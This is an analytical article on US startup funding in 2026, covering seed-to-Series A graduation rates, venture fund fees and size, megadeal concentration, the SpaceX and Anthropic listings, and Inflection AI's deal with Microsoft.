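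Higher valuations would raise the bar even if investors were no stricter. In 2021, a company with $1 million of ARR at the median valuation of about $34 million was valued at 34 times its ARR. At the 2026 median of $64 million, a company would need $1.9 million of ARR for the same multiple. Wincek's claim is compatible with this increase. The founder in the deleted post expected to exceed it by far, which means the investor had become more selective as well as facing higher prices.

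Revenue may also be weaker evidence than it used to be. Andy Triedman of the venture firm Theory Ventures told Dowd that AI tools help young companies generate revenue more efficiently, which he sees as a reason for investors to pay more. But this also lets more startups reach $1 million in revenue, so that milestone no longer sets a company apart. Revenue figures are also less dependable for companies that charge by usage, as River does.

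The time companies take to reach a Series A gives some support to the idea that investors now expect more of them. Fenwick found that the median gap between the seed round and the Series A was still long by historical standards in early 2026, and that investors were looking for mature operations and efficient use of money. Companies may need longer to qualify, but a startup might also wait because it still has cash or because investors have lost interest in its industry.

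Stanford and colleagues, by contrast, say the time between rounds has shortened, especially for AI companies. Both findings can be true if a minority of AI startups raise money within months while the median company takes longer than it used to. For example, Mirendil raised money in less than five months with no revenue, while a payroll software company with $1 million of ARR may have to keep growing for another year.

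In principle, the ordinary Series A company should benefit from the rush toward famous AI founders. Walker argues in *Series A liftoff* that if the largest funds are fighting over a small group of founders, other investors can find good ones whom nobody is chasing, at better prices. But he admits that "the pull of consensus is strong". An investor who backs an unfashionable company needs others to fund its Series B, and they may prefer the same small group.

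## Startups trying to move from seed to Series A

Of the startups on Carta that raised a seed round in the first quarter of 2022, 15.4% had raised a Series A two years later, compared with 30.6% of those that raised seed money in early 2018. Investors call this the graduation rate, the share of startups funded at one stage that raise the next within a stated time. *The 15% Truth*, an investor's newsletter that quotes both figures, treats the fall as structural. But startups that raised seed money in 2024 have been reaching Series A faster, and investors seem to be turning more founders away before the seed round.

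### The number of rounds and the odds

A founder's odds of raising a Series A can change a lot even when the number of rounds stays flat. For example, if investors fund 1,200 rounds and 4,000 startups want one, the odds are 30%. With the same number of rounds the next year, the odds would fall to 24% if 5,000 startups wanted one, or rise to 40% if only 3,000 did.

Startups that fail to raise a round in one year often try again in the next, so a very large group can make it harder for later groups to raise. *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A* (Walker, 2025) attributes the lower graduation rates from seed to Series A partly to a surge in the number of seed-funded companies on Carta in 2021. Many of those companies sought a Series A in 2022 and 2023, when investors were pulling back.

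Investors had a similar worry in 2012. Fortune (2012) measured that year's "Series A crunch" by dividing the number of Series A deals by the number of seed deals a year earlier. The ratio fell from 109% to 91% in 2011 and to 65% in 2012. A true graduation rate can't exceed 100%, so some of the Series A companies must have skipped the seed round or raised it in another year. Carta avoids this problem by following the same companies over time.

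Better record-keeping can also make the odds of reaching Series A appear to fall. In AVC's *Supply And Demand* (2018), the investor Fred Wilson agreed that a smaller share of seed-funded companies was reaching Series A, but rejected the idea that the share had dropped from over 80% to under 30% in ten years. Databases had missed many 2010 seed rounds, probably including those of many companies that never raised again.

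### The groups of 2021 to 2024

The table shows Carta's graduation rates from seed to Series A, with startups grouped by when they raised their seed round. The rates come from *The 15% Truth*, *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation* (Walker, 2025), and *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026), which covers 12,249 seed rounds.

| Seed round raised | Time since seed round | Share that had raised a Series A |
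|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2018 | 2 years | 30.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 2 years | 32.6% |
| First quarter of 2021 | 2 years | 32.7% |
| First quarter of 2022 | 2 years | 15.4% |
| All of 2022 | 3 years | about 25% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1 year | 12.9% |

Startups that raised seed money in early 2021 were as likely to reach Series A as those from before the boom, probably because many of them raised their Series A before the market fell in 2022. Startups that raised seed money a year later had to look for a Series A after the market had fallen. The share of startups reaching Series A has stayed below 30% for every quarterly group since the third quarter of 2021.

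The share of 2022 seed startups that had raised a Series A rose from roughly 15% to about 25% in their third year. Walker still doubts that many more of them will do so. They raised seed money just before investors turned to AI, and some are now pitching 2022 business plans that investors no longer want.

The data for 2023 is less detailed. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* puts the recent two-year rate at 14–17%, which probably describes the 2022 and 2023 groups, since they were the latest to have had two full years.

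Startups that raised seed rounds in 2024 appear to be doing better. Of the third-quarter group, 12.9% had raised a Series A after one year, the highest one-year share since the group from the third quarter of 2021. The early 2022 group took two years to reach a slightly higher share. The 2024 startups' early progress doesn't guarantee a strong second year, because a few sought-after AI companies may have raised quickly while the rest wait as long as before.

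### Why published rates differ

Other published rates are much higher. In Bonenkamp's *Series A Funding Statistics* (2026), a founder cites rates from the data company Dealroom of 44% for the Bay Area and 36% for New York. Walker found that 51% of Carta startups that raised seed money in 2020 had raised at least a Series A by November 2025. These figures can be compatible with a national rate of 15%.

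The rates differ mainly in how long the startups had to raise. Walker's 51% has no two-year limit, so those companies had about five years. Only 24% of the 2022 startups had raised a Series A by the same open-ended count, but they had two years less to do it. Bonenkamp gives no time limit for Dealroom's rates, which would be surprisingly high for recent groups if they covered only two years, but are ordinary if they are open-ended.

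Two years is also a short time to get from seed to Series A in a slow market. Bonenkamp quotes Carta's finding that the median company raising a Series A in the fourth quarter of 2024 had raised its seed round 774 days earlier. A two-year graduation rate would therefore count more than half of those companies as failures. The median wait had fallen to 616 days by the second quarter of 2025, and Sierra Ventures puts it at about 1.9 years for the second half of that year.

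Carta's own figures also differ. *Taking Stock of the Seed Stage* quotes Walker as saying that 17.6% of startups that raised seed money in 2021 reached Series A within two years, but the table shows 32.7% for the first quarter of 2021. If the four quarterly groups were the same size, the other three would have to average 12.6% for the full-year rate to be 17.6%. That is lower than the rate for early 2022, when conditions were worse, so Carta almost certainly calculated the two figures with different methods or from records of different dates.

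Sources probably differ in which rounds they count. *Has It Ever Been Harder to Get From Seed to Series A* (Walker, 2024) counted only startups that had sold shares at a fixed price in their seed round and then raised a primary Series A, meaning a new round rather than an extension. By that definition, the rate for the second quarter of 2018 was 25.9%, and about 25% was normal before the boom. A broader definition would give a higher rate for the same companies.

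These differences are too small to explain the fall after 2021. Carta's rate halved between groups of the same age, and in the 2024 analysis, which used a narrower definition, the 2022 and 2023 groups had the lowest rates of the previous five or six years. The rate before the fall is less certain, somewhere between 25% and 33% depending on the quarter and the definition.

### How many startups have seed money

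The number of seed rounds in 2025 and 2026 will affect how many companies compete for a Series A in 2027 and 2028, and Carta's records suggest that fewer will. Development Corporate's *State of Seed Winter 2025* reports Carta's estimate of priced seed rounds, and *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year* (Neville, 2026) gives the total raised. Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026) covers the smaller sums that many startups raise before a seed round, through SAFEs and convertible notes (loans that later turn into shares).

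| On Carta | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced seed rounds | 2,438 in 2022 | 1,494 in 2025 | −39% |
| Seed money, January–June | $6.5 billion in 2025 | $3.8 billion in 2026 | −42% |
| Pre-seed SAFEs and notes, April–June | 14,825 in 2025 | 11,500 in 2026 | −22% |

Carta's 2026 figures were still incomplete, so they probably overstate the last two falls. The three-year fall in priced rounds is harder to attribute to late reporting, but some of it may be due to startups raising seed money on SAFEs instead.

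Even if Fortune is right that the number of Series A rounds is flat, startups that have already raised seed money could have better odds of raising a Series A because there are fewer of them. If 15.4% of the 2,438 seed-funded companies from 2022 raised a Series A within two years, about 375 did. The same number of rounds among the 1,494 companies from 2025 would give a graduation rate of 25%, back to Walker's pre-boom norm. This calculation applies the rate for one quarter to a whole year. The rate also excludes founders who couldn't raise a seed round.

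Crunchbase's figures also show seed money becoming more concentrated in the largest rounds. Pipelineroad (2026), which summarizes them, reports that US startups raised $19.4 billion of seed money in 2025. About 360 rounds, or 9% of seed rounds above $200,000, were for $10 million or more. Pipelineroad's wording is unclear, but these large rounds appear to have taken 51% of the money, up from a third in 2024. If so, they averaged about $27 million, while the other 3,600 or so averaged $2.6 million.

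Most seed rounds are still small. By Crunchbase's count, rounds of $5 million or less made up 93% of seed deals in 2018 and 75% in 2025. In *Why is the sub-$5 million seed round shrinking?*, the investor Tunguz cites a much lower PitchBook figure, 33% for 2024. That is hard to reconcile with PitchBook's median seed round of $3.5 million in 2025, which means at least half of that year's rounds were under $5 million. The 33% may be a share of the money raised rather than of the number of rounds. PitchBook's median seed round fell to $3.0 million in the first half of 2026, although the median rose at every later funding stage.

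Valuations have spread out in the same way. Walker (2026) reports in *Carta Data LinkedIn* a median seed valuation of $24.3 million for software companies. The top 5% of all seed rounds on Carta had valuations above $200.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $72.2 million a year earlier.

Mid-sized pre-seed rounds are becoming less common. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Pre-Seed Funding Ecosystem Shows Signs of Stability in Early 2026* (2026), about 3,000 US companies on Carta raised pre-seed money in the first quarter. Rounds of $1 million to $2.5 million made up 18% of the total, down from 24% three years earlier. Carta's *A disappearing middle* reports that rounds under $250,000 reached 35% at the end of 2025. A founder with $200,000 may be able to build a first version of a product with AI tools, but probably can't hire anyone to sell it.

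PitchBook's estimates suggest that the number of companies raising venture money for the first time has recovered since 2024. In its *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, Stanford counted 5,722 such companies in 2021 and 4,679 in 2024, and projected 5,539 for 2025. PitchBook's later estimate for the first half of 2026 is much higher and on pace for a record, but it uses a different method. Carta, however, counted only 4,859 rounds at all stages in 2025, its lowest total in at least six years, and J.P. Morgan's *Innovation Economy Update* (2026) describes capital as spread over the fewest deals this decade.

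PitchBook and Carta may both be right. PitchBook's count of first financings can include tiny investments, while Carta's seed count includes only priced rounds. If more startups are raising a little money and fewer are raising a full seed round, PitchBook's count can rise while Carta's falls. The toughest competition would then be for the seed round, and startups that raise one would have better odds of reaching a Series A. If PitchBook's newcomers later raise seed rounds, competition for a Series A will get worse again in about two years.

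### Who gets through

*Seed to Series A Graduation Is Falling in Every Sector* (Walker, 2025) found that the share of seed startups raising a Series A fell in every industry after 2021. Financial technology had one of the higher rates during the boom, when 41.5% of its 2020 seed group raised a Series A in under two years. Walker thinks rates around 40% reflected misplaced hype. Hardware companies held up best after the boom, though the differences between industries were fairly small.

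AI companies now have a clear advantage in raising a second round. PitchBook-NVCA found that 12.1% of AI companies that raised their first venture round in 2025 had raised a second by the end of June 2026, compared with 6.9% of other companies. The second round isn't always a Series A, and the AI companies that investors backed may have been stronger to begin with.

Dealroom's rates vary widely by place. The Bay Area's rate is 44%, followed by Austin and San Diego at 39%, Boston at 38%, and New York and Seattle at 36%. The rate is 25% in Miami and 21% in North Carolina's Research Triangle. Bonenkamp warns that these rates are not an individual company's probability of raising a round. Companies in different cities also differ in other ways, such as industry.

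After the seed round, money is easier to find in the Bay Area. PitchBook's *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (2026) puts unspent venture money there at $135.8 billion, about three times New York's $44.3 billion. Carta's *Silicon Valley Stays Dominant but Ecosystems Are Rising* reports that Bay Area startups raised 18% of the money in small pre-seed rounds and 53% of the money in Series C rounds. Although starting a company elsewhere has become fairly common, raising large sums elsewhere is still uncommon. Some founders also move to San Francisco between rounds, which would increase the city's share of later funding even if the location didn't help them raise it.

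The data on founders' sex cover who receives funding but do not include how many companies move from one stage to the next. In the first half of 2026, all-male teams accounted for 78.2% of first venture rounds, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Companies with at least one female founder made up about 22% of first rounds but 13.8% of all venture deals. All-female teams accounted for 5.1% of all deals and 0.7% of the money.

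That gap could mean that companies with a female founder are less likely to raise again, that more women have started companies recently, or that PitchBook knows the founders' sex for fewer of the new companies. Later stages also made up a record share of deals for companies with a female founder, which doesn't suggest that women are simply dropping out after the first round. A graduation rate for each group would show whether companies with a female founder are less likely to raise again.

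Evidence on whether a famous previous employer helps founders raise a Series A is mostly anecdotal. Chittum gives only two examples, Mirendil and TypeSafe, and their rounds were too large to show how much it helps someone raising $12 million. News coverage also leaves out the many former Google employees who never raised a Series A.

Walker said on Product Market Fit Show's *Q3 2025 w/Carta* that companies in the smallest quarter of seed rounds were failing at twice the rate. A small round gives a company less time, but the higher failure rate may also reflect investors' tendency to offer less to companies they doubt. Solo founders may be especially exposed, since CED's *What Seed Looks Like Now* (2026) reports that their numbers have grown while they get a smaller share of seed money.

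*Seed Series A and B Startups Fail at Similar Rates* (Walker, 2026) found that about the same share of companies reached the next stage within two years of a seed round, a Series A, or a Series B.

### What happens without a Series A

A hypothetical software company raises $4.1 million, the median seed round in Walker's 2026 software sample. Each month it spends $200,000 and takes in an average of $60,000 from customers, so it loses $140,000. After two years it has $740,000 left, enough for about five more months, and no investor has offered to lead its Series A.

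| Choice | What follows |
|---|---|
| Existing investors lend another $1 million | The money lasts about 12 months instead of 5 |
| The company cuts spending to $90,000 a month | The money lasts about 25 months, and the company breaks even if revenue grows by half |
| A larger company buys it for $3 million | Investors who are owed their $4.1 million first take everything, and the founders get nothing for their shares |
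| The founders close it | Investors get back whatever is left after debts and closing costs |

A graduation rate initially counts all four as failures. The loan, usually called a bridge, may only delay a company's closure. *The Big Reset in Seed to Series A Graduation Rates* argues that without the bridges and extensions of 2022, more companies would have tried and failed to raise a Series A, and the tighter market would have been visible sooner. Some companies that take a bridge do raise a Series A later, which may help explain why the 2022 groups' graduation rates improved in their third year.

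Chronograph's *The Series A Crunch* reports that closures of seed-stage companies rose 102% in the year to the first quarter of 2024, compared with 58% for startups overall. Some of that increase was inevitable once the very large 2021 group began to run out of money.

The company that cuts its spending may do well. With revenue of $90,000 a month, it can pay its staff and survive without new investment, and its founders keep their shares. In a PitchBook-NVCA interview, Rick Zullo of the venture firm Equal Ventures said he deliberately backs some "cash cows", businesses that grow on their own income without more venture money. He complained that strong companies like these can look like "zombies" in a venture portfolio because they are out of fashion with later investors.

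A business with $1 million a year in revenue can give its founders a decent living, but it won't cover a venture fund's losses elsewhere. An investor may therefore push the founders to keep spending and try again for a Series A, even when stopping would be safer for the founders.

Some founders plan to raise only a seed round, which investors call seed-strapping. If enough founders do this, a low graduation rate from seed to Series A reflects their choices as well as investors' refusals. Walker thinks this explains only a small part of the low rate, because seed-strapping is less common than people believe and many founders who plan to do it try to raise more later.

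Choosing not to raise a Series A would have to be very common to account for the whole decline. If a quarter of the companies that wanted a Series A still got one within two years, as before the boom, an overall rate of 15.4% would mean that 38% of seed-funded companies didn't want one. Rates also fell in biotech, where companies can rarely fund themselves from revenue because they may spend years on research before they have anything to sell.

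Cheaper software development could make seed-strapping more common among companies founded in 2025 and 2026. Carta reports that some hardware companies are also relying less on investors by borrowing to build their products before they raise large rounds, so their founders give up fewer shares. Lenders expect repayment whether or not the product sells, so borrowing suits a company with firm orders or equipment to pledge better than one still looking for its first customer.

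## Large venture funds and their move into early rounds

Five venture firms raised 73.1% of the money investors committed to US venture funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA. The next ten raised 15.4%, which left 11.5% for all the others. The most active large firms have also invested more in young companies. Andreessen Horowitz, which led TypeSafe's Series A, made 46 seed and early-stage investments that quarter. General Catalyst, a lead investor in River, made 25, and Sequoia Capital made 22.

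Large venture funds invest at multiple stages, so they can buy a small stake in a seed round and put in hundreds of millions of dollars later. Their size affects both what they can pay for a Series A and how much they need to earn from it.

### How a fund pays its managers

The table applies the usual fee of 2% a year and 20% share of profits to two invented funds.

| | $150 million fund | $5 billion fund |
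|---|---|---|
| Fee for one year | $3 million | $100 million |
| Fees over ten years | $30 million | $1 billion |
| Left to invest | $120 million | $4 billion |
| Managers' share of profits if investors' money triples | $60 million | $2 billion |

Many funds lower the fee once they stop making new investments, so the ten-year totals are upper estimates. If the fee stayed at 2%, the larger fund would have to turn $4 billion of investments into $5 billion, a 25% gain, before its investors broke even.

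The fee gives a firm a reason to raise a bigger fund even if its returns fall. A $5 billion fund that only gave investors their money back would still pay its managers up to $1 billion. The managers of a $150 million fund that returned five times its investors' money would earn about $150 million, mostly from profits. The large firm's managers can therefore earn a lot for a decade without picking good companies, although the firm has many more people to pay and poor results would make its next fund harder to raise.

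Many investors in venture funds have waited a long time for their money. PitchBook-NVCA found that the median North American fund started since 2019 has a single-digit annual return, and that the median fund of the past decade has paid out less cash than its investors put in. Some of these funds are only a few years old and have had little time to sell their investments. But nearly 45% of unicorns, private startups worth at least $1 billion, raised their first venture round in 2016 or earlier.

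A large fund also needs much larger successes. If a fund owns 20% of a company that sells for $600 million, it receives $120 million. That is 80% of a $150 million fund, and four such sales would more than triple investors' money. The same $120 million is 2.4% of a $5 billion fund, which would need 125 such sales to triple investors' money. The larger fund therefore has to own part of a few companies worth tens of billions of dollars. An early stake helps because it usually comes with a right to buy more shares in later rounds, when the winners are easier to identify.

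### A $10 million cheque and a $50 million cheque

Wincek told Chittum that the difference between these two cheques is "actually pretty de minimis" for a multi-stage firm. She is right if the difference is measured by how much of its fund the firm would lose if the investment failed.

| Cheque | Share of a $150 million fund | Share of a $5 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6.7% | 0.2% |
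| $50 million | 33% | 1% |

A $5 billion fund could make a hundred investments of $50 million. A $150 million fund could make only three, with nothing left for fees, and would lose a third of its money if one company failed.

The larger cheque also tends to raise the company's valuation, even if nothing about the company has changed. The invented startup described earlier had a pre-money valuation of $48 million. An investor putting in $50 million at that valuation would own 51% of the company, which few founders would accept. To invest $50 million for a 20% stake, the investor would have to agree to a pre-money valuation of $200 million.

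For a single successful company, the higher price hardly matters. If the company later sells for $5 billion, a 20% stake is worth $1 billion before dilution. The fund's profit is $990 million if it paid $10 million for the stake and $950 million if it paid $50 million.

But a fund doesn't know which company will succeed, so it also pays the higher price for the failures. Suppose it buys 20% of each of 50 startups, and one sells for $5 billion while the other 49 fail. The fund receives $1 billion, which is double what it spent if each stake cost $10 million, but a loss of $1.5 billion if each cost $50 million.

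Andreessen Horowitz made 46 investments in one quarter, and adding $40 million to each would have cost $1.84 billion. Most of the 46 were probably much smaller than $50 million, since the count includes seed rounds. Even a very large firm can ignore an extra $40 million for only a small number of companies, which is consistent with a few enormous Series A rounds and a median below $20 million.

### The company a high price requires

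Suppose an investor enters at a post-money valuation *V*, keeps a fraction *r* of its original stake after later dilution, and wants *m* times its money. The company must then become worth *mV*/*r*. The table shows the company value needed for a tenfold return, first with no dilution and then with three further rounds that each sell 15% of the company. Those rounds would leave the investor with about 61% of its original stake (0.85³). The table treats all valuations as post-money.

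| Entry valuation | Value needed without dilution | Value needed after three more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million (the invented startup) | $600 million | $977 million |
| $5 billion (Mirendil, as reported) | $50 billion | $81 billion |
| $7.5 billion (TypeSafe) | $75 billion | $122 billion |

An investor that bought in at a $7.5 billion valuation and was not diluted would get back eight times its money in a $60 billion sale, the size of Cursor's.

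The tenfold target is not excessive if most of the fund's other investments fail. If each investment has a one-in-ten chance of returning ten times the money and otherwise loses everything, the fund only breaks even on average. But investors who buy in at a $7.5 billion valuation may think the company is much less likely to fail than an ordinary startup, and so accept a smaller multiple. For a threefold return, TypeSafe would have to be worth $22.5 billion before accounting for dilution, which is still a high valuation for a company that has not disclosed its revenue.

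High share prices set in a boom can fall later, as they did after 2021. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, describes PitchBook's findings from Forge, a marketplace for existing stakes in private companies. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 traded at a median discount of 59.1% to the price of that round. The discount was 4.7% for companies that last raised in 2025 and zero for those that raised in 2026.

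The 59.1% discount overstates how much a typical 2021 investor lost. Most of the strongest companies of 2021 have raised money again, so they are no longer in the group that last raised that year, and many of those still in it couldn't find new investors. Dina therefore goes too far in concluding that two businesses with the same revenue get different prices only because of the year on their last term sheet. The discount still shows that a private valuation can stay unchanged for years after buyers stop believing it.

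### Where the money went in 2026

US startups raised a record $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, 30% more than in all of 2025, according to a July Fortune article (Garfinkle, 2026). AI companies received 86% of it. The total includes money from corporations and other outside investors, because PitchBook, which supplied the data, counts entire rounds, although the headline describes it all as venture capitalists' money.

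Most of the $412.7 billion went into megadeals, rounds of $100 million or more. Garfinkle put their share at 91% in July, while PitchBook's August report on valuations, which Dina cites, put it at 87.5%. Neither article explains the difference.

Four late-stage rounds raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for much of this concentration. *As mega-funds grab 72% of all capital raised* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that these rounds made up 86.4% of the $274.2 billion in late-stage money invested by the end of May. That is about $237 billion, or 57% of the total for the first half. Excluding these rounds, startups raised about $176 billion, and megadeals still took 71% to 79% of it.

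Smaller rounds were still well funded by historical standards. If megadeals accounted for 87.5% to 91% of funding, all other rounds raised $37 billion to $52 billion in six months, or $74 billion to $103 billion annualized. PitchBook-NVCA puts the entire US venture market, including megadeals, at $83.7 billion in 2016 and $93.6 billion in 2017. Inflation makes the recent sums worth less, but most of the concentration comes from growth in megadeals.

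Startup funding fell from $267.2 billion in the first quarter to about $146 billion in the second. It fell again to about $103 billion in the third, if the nine-month total that Dominguez reported is comparable. These swings depend heavily on when a few labs close their rounds. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in the first quarter, and without the five largest deals, that quarter's total would have been about $72 billion.

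Money going into venture funds is also concentrated in large funds. By June, funds of more than $1 billion had raised almost 72% of the new money that year, Garfinkle reported, while first-time managers had raised less than 10%. More funds of over $1 billion closed in the first quarter than in all of 2025.

Series A rounds are less lopsided than the market as a whole. The average round in the first quarter was $39.6 million, about twice PitchBook-NVCA's median of $19.6 million. According to Dina, AI companies' valuations were roughly double those of other companies at Series A, but 6.6 times as high at Series D and later. The 87.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to a founder's odds of raising $15 million.

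### Do large funds leave others short?

The argument for paying high prices is that the biggest winners are rare. A 1% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $10 billion, enough to repay a $5 billion fund twice. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz reasoned similarly when he compared TypeSafe with Cursor. A firm that expects another Cursor can justify a price that would be absurd for an ordinary software company.

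Another reason, according to PitchBook-NVCA, is that AI is developing so fast that companies with more cash and large investors can move more quickly and win. If so, a large round improves a company's chances, which justifies part of the high price. But the advantage shrinks when competitors have just as much money. TypeSafe's $870 million is a lot compared with most startups' funding, but not compared with OpenAI's.

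Kyle Stanford, who directs PitchBook's research on US venture capital, worries about the effect on other investors. He told Garfinkle that the largest firms "win deals by pricing out the rest of the market" and that, if their strategy keeps producing returns, they will also dominate the competition for investors' money. He accepts, then, that the large firms could turn out to be right about the prices.

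Josh Wolfe of the venture firm Lux Capital thinks 90% of the more than 3,000 US venture firms won't survive the decade. That seems too fast, because a firm that raised a ten-year fund in 2024 will normally still be managing it in 2034, even if it never raises another. But many firms could stop making new investments long before they close, which would still hurt founders.

Critics also argue that surplus capital raises prices. PitchBook-NVCA describes an "era of consensus deals", in which firms with unspent money invest in the same companies and push up their valuations. The median Series A pre-money valuation rose from $21 million in 2020 to $62 million in the first quarter of 2026, which is consistent with this argument.

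A large supply of money is not enough to keep Series A prices high. The number of venture funds over $1 billion reached a high in 2022, yet Series A valuations were weak in 2023. Investors had the money but held on to it. Large funds make very high prices possible, but confidence in AI probably explains why firms are willing to pay them now.

The claim that large funds leave other founders short has less support so far. In June PitchBook expected more than 7,000 companies to raise their first venture money in 2026, which would be a record, and its later estimates were higher. The number of early-stage deals has also risen over the past four quarters. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator each made 46 early investments in the first quarter, and together with General Catalyst and Sequoia they made 139. PitchBook estimated that there were 4,594 US venture deals of all kinds that quarter, so the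 four investors' early investments made up no more than about 3% of the total.

Smaller venture firms are the ones having trouble raising new funds. A small firm that raised money in 2023 or 2024 can still back startups in 2026. If it can't raise another fund, founders may not notice until 2027 or 2028. A stable number of Series A rounds today therefore doesn't rule out a shortage later.

Smaller firms can still compete by avoiding the most popular companies, as Walker suggests and Zullo already does. The figures for the $150 million fund support this approach, since the fund would more than triple its money if just four of its companies sold for $600 million each. But these firms depend on later investors or buyers wanting companies of that size.

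### How a stock market listing pays investors back

A venture fund makes money for its investors when it sells its shares in a company, either to another company or on the stock market. An initial public offering (IPO) doesn't usually pay the fund directly, because the company sells new shares and keeps the money. Early shareholders normally agree not to sell for a period called a lock-up. After that, the fund sells its shares or hands them to its own investors, who get their original money back before the managers take a cut of the profit.

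Most of the value of venture-backed exits in 2026 has come from SpaceX. Garfinkle reported $2.2 trillion of exits in the first half of the year, including $1.7 trillion from SpaceX's public listing and $250 billion from its merger with xAI. All other exits totaled about $250 billion.

These figures measure each company's value, not the cash that investors received. According to *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak* (Holloway, 2026), SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. It therefore sold only about 4% of the company in the offering. Existing shareholders still held the rest, and could gain or lose a great deal before they sold.

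SpaceX priced its shares at $135 in its June IPO, and they climbed above $225 (Brown, 2026, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*). On 15 July they fell to $134, below the IPO price for the first time (The Straits Times, 2026, *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price*). More than 900 million shares were locked up until 6 August (Towfighi, 2026, *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here’s what to know*). By 4 September the price was less than half its peak.

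That fall would have cut the value of a fund's stake of one million shares from $225 million to about $112 million. A fund that bought cheaply years earlier would still have made a large profit, but people who bought at the IPO price had lost money. SpaceX earned $4.4 billion in the third quarter, though its capital spending exceeded its revenue by $5 billion. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) reported that the shares fell another 2.2% between 10 and 12 November.

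Anthropic listed on 19 November, the day Fortune published its article on Series A rounds. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were priced at $83, and Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they first closed at just over $97. Bhuiyan (2026) put the company's value at $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*.

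Anthropic's shares fell more than 10% on the second day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*) and were trading below $83 by 24 November (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). On 3 December they rose 8.3% to a record close (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高*). The next morning they reached $124.17, then dropped to $114.44, still 38% above the IPO price (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

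Chittum wrote that Anthropic's listing would test whether private-market enthusiasm matched reality. Anthropic failed that test on 24 November but was passing it ten days later, so two weeks of trading can't settle the question. The prospectus may be more useful. Stanford said in July that investors needed a big lab to go public to see what AI costs. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and a loss of $104 billion over nine months, much of it from a one-off charge.

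A high price for Anthropic makes it easier to believe that an AI startup can become worth more than $1 trillion. It is much weaker evidence for the price of a company like Mirendil, which had no disclosed revenue when it raised its Series A. Anthropic had billions of dollars in sales, and public investors could read its accounts before buying shares.

The two listings also do little for funds that own neither company. Stanford told Garfinkle that medium-sized companies hoping to go public have to fight for the "B-squad" at the investment banks, because the best teams are working on SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first quarter, investors put about $72 billion into US startups, excluding the five largest deals. The companies that were sold or listed, excluding the five largest exits, were worth about $47 billion, so even if venture funds had owned all of them outright, they would have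 got back less than investors were putting into new rounds.

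## Earlier companies that raised very large sums early

Well-known AI founders were already raising a billion dollars or more for early-stage companies before 2026. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and Microsoft hired almost all of its team nine months later. Thinking Machines Lab raised a $2 billion seed round in 2025. Four of its six co-founders have left, but in November 2026 it was discussing a new round at more than three times its earlier valuation.

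### Inflection AI: a chatbot few people used

Mustafa Suleyman founded Inflection in March 2022 with the AI researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for about $650 million. Inflection first raised $225 million, then $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation. According to Fortune (2023), investors were paying for very large AI models and the personal digital assistants that would run on them.

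Inflection designed its chatbot, Pi, to be kinder and more emotionally perceptive than its rivals. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's ruling *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) found that Pi was about as intelligent and accurate as many competing chatbots. But Pi had a very small share of UK visits to chatbot sites and, unlike many competitors, had not built or kept its audience. Rivals could also easily copy its features if users came to value them. Suleyman told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Daily Maverick, that Inflection had not found an effective business model.

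On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues at Inflection, around 70 people by VentureBeat's count. It did not buy Inflection. Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence to sell Inflection's model and $33 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. First-round investors were to get $1.50 for each dollar they had put in, and second-round investors $1.10.

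| Investors | Put in | Promised per dollar | Total promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $225 million | $1.50 | $338 million |
| Second round | $1,300 million | $1.10 | $1,430 million |
| Both | $1,525 million | $1.16 | $1,768 million |

Microsoft's $653 million covers little more than a third of that total. The South China Morning Post reported that Inflection was also seeking a partial refund from CoreWeave, which rented it computing power. But Inflection would have needed another $1.1 billion to pay everyone in full from cash, almost three quarters of all the money it had raised. VentureBeat reported that it had spent a large part of that money on Pi.

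An internal document that Fast Company saw gives a much smaller figure for buying back investors' shares, $380 million, which is close to what first-round investors alone were owed. Perhaps many second-round investors kept their shares or received something other than immediate cash. The promised returns are therefore better established than the amounts investors collected.

Even if Inflection paid in full, a 10% gain in nine months is the kind of return a lender earns, and it is poor for a venture fund. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* reports that Hoffman said investors would have a "good outcome", which was true compared with losing everything. But he was also on Microsoft's board, and Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money, so the price is a doubtful guide to what an unconnected buyer would have paid.

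### What a famous team is worth to a buyer

Microsoft mainly wanted Inflection's staff and the right to use what they had made, so the regulator treated the arrangement as a merger. Microsoft told the regulator that it didn't want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand. The regulator allowed the merger because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to do much harm.

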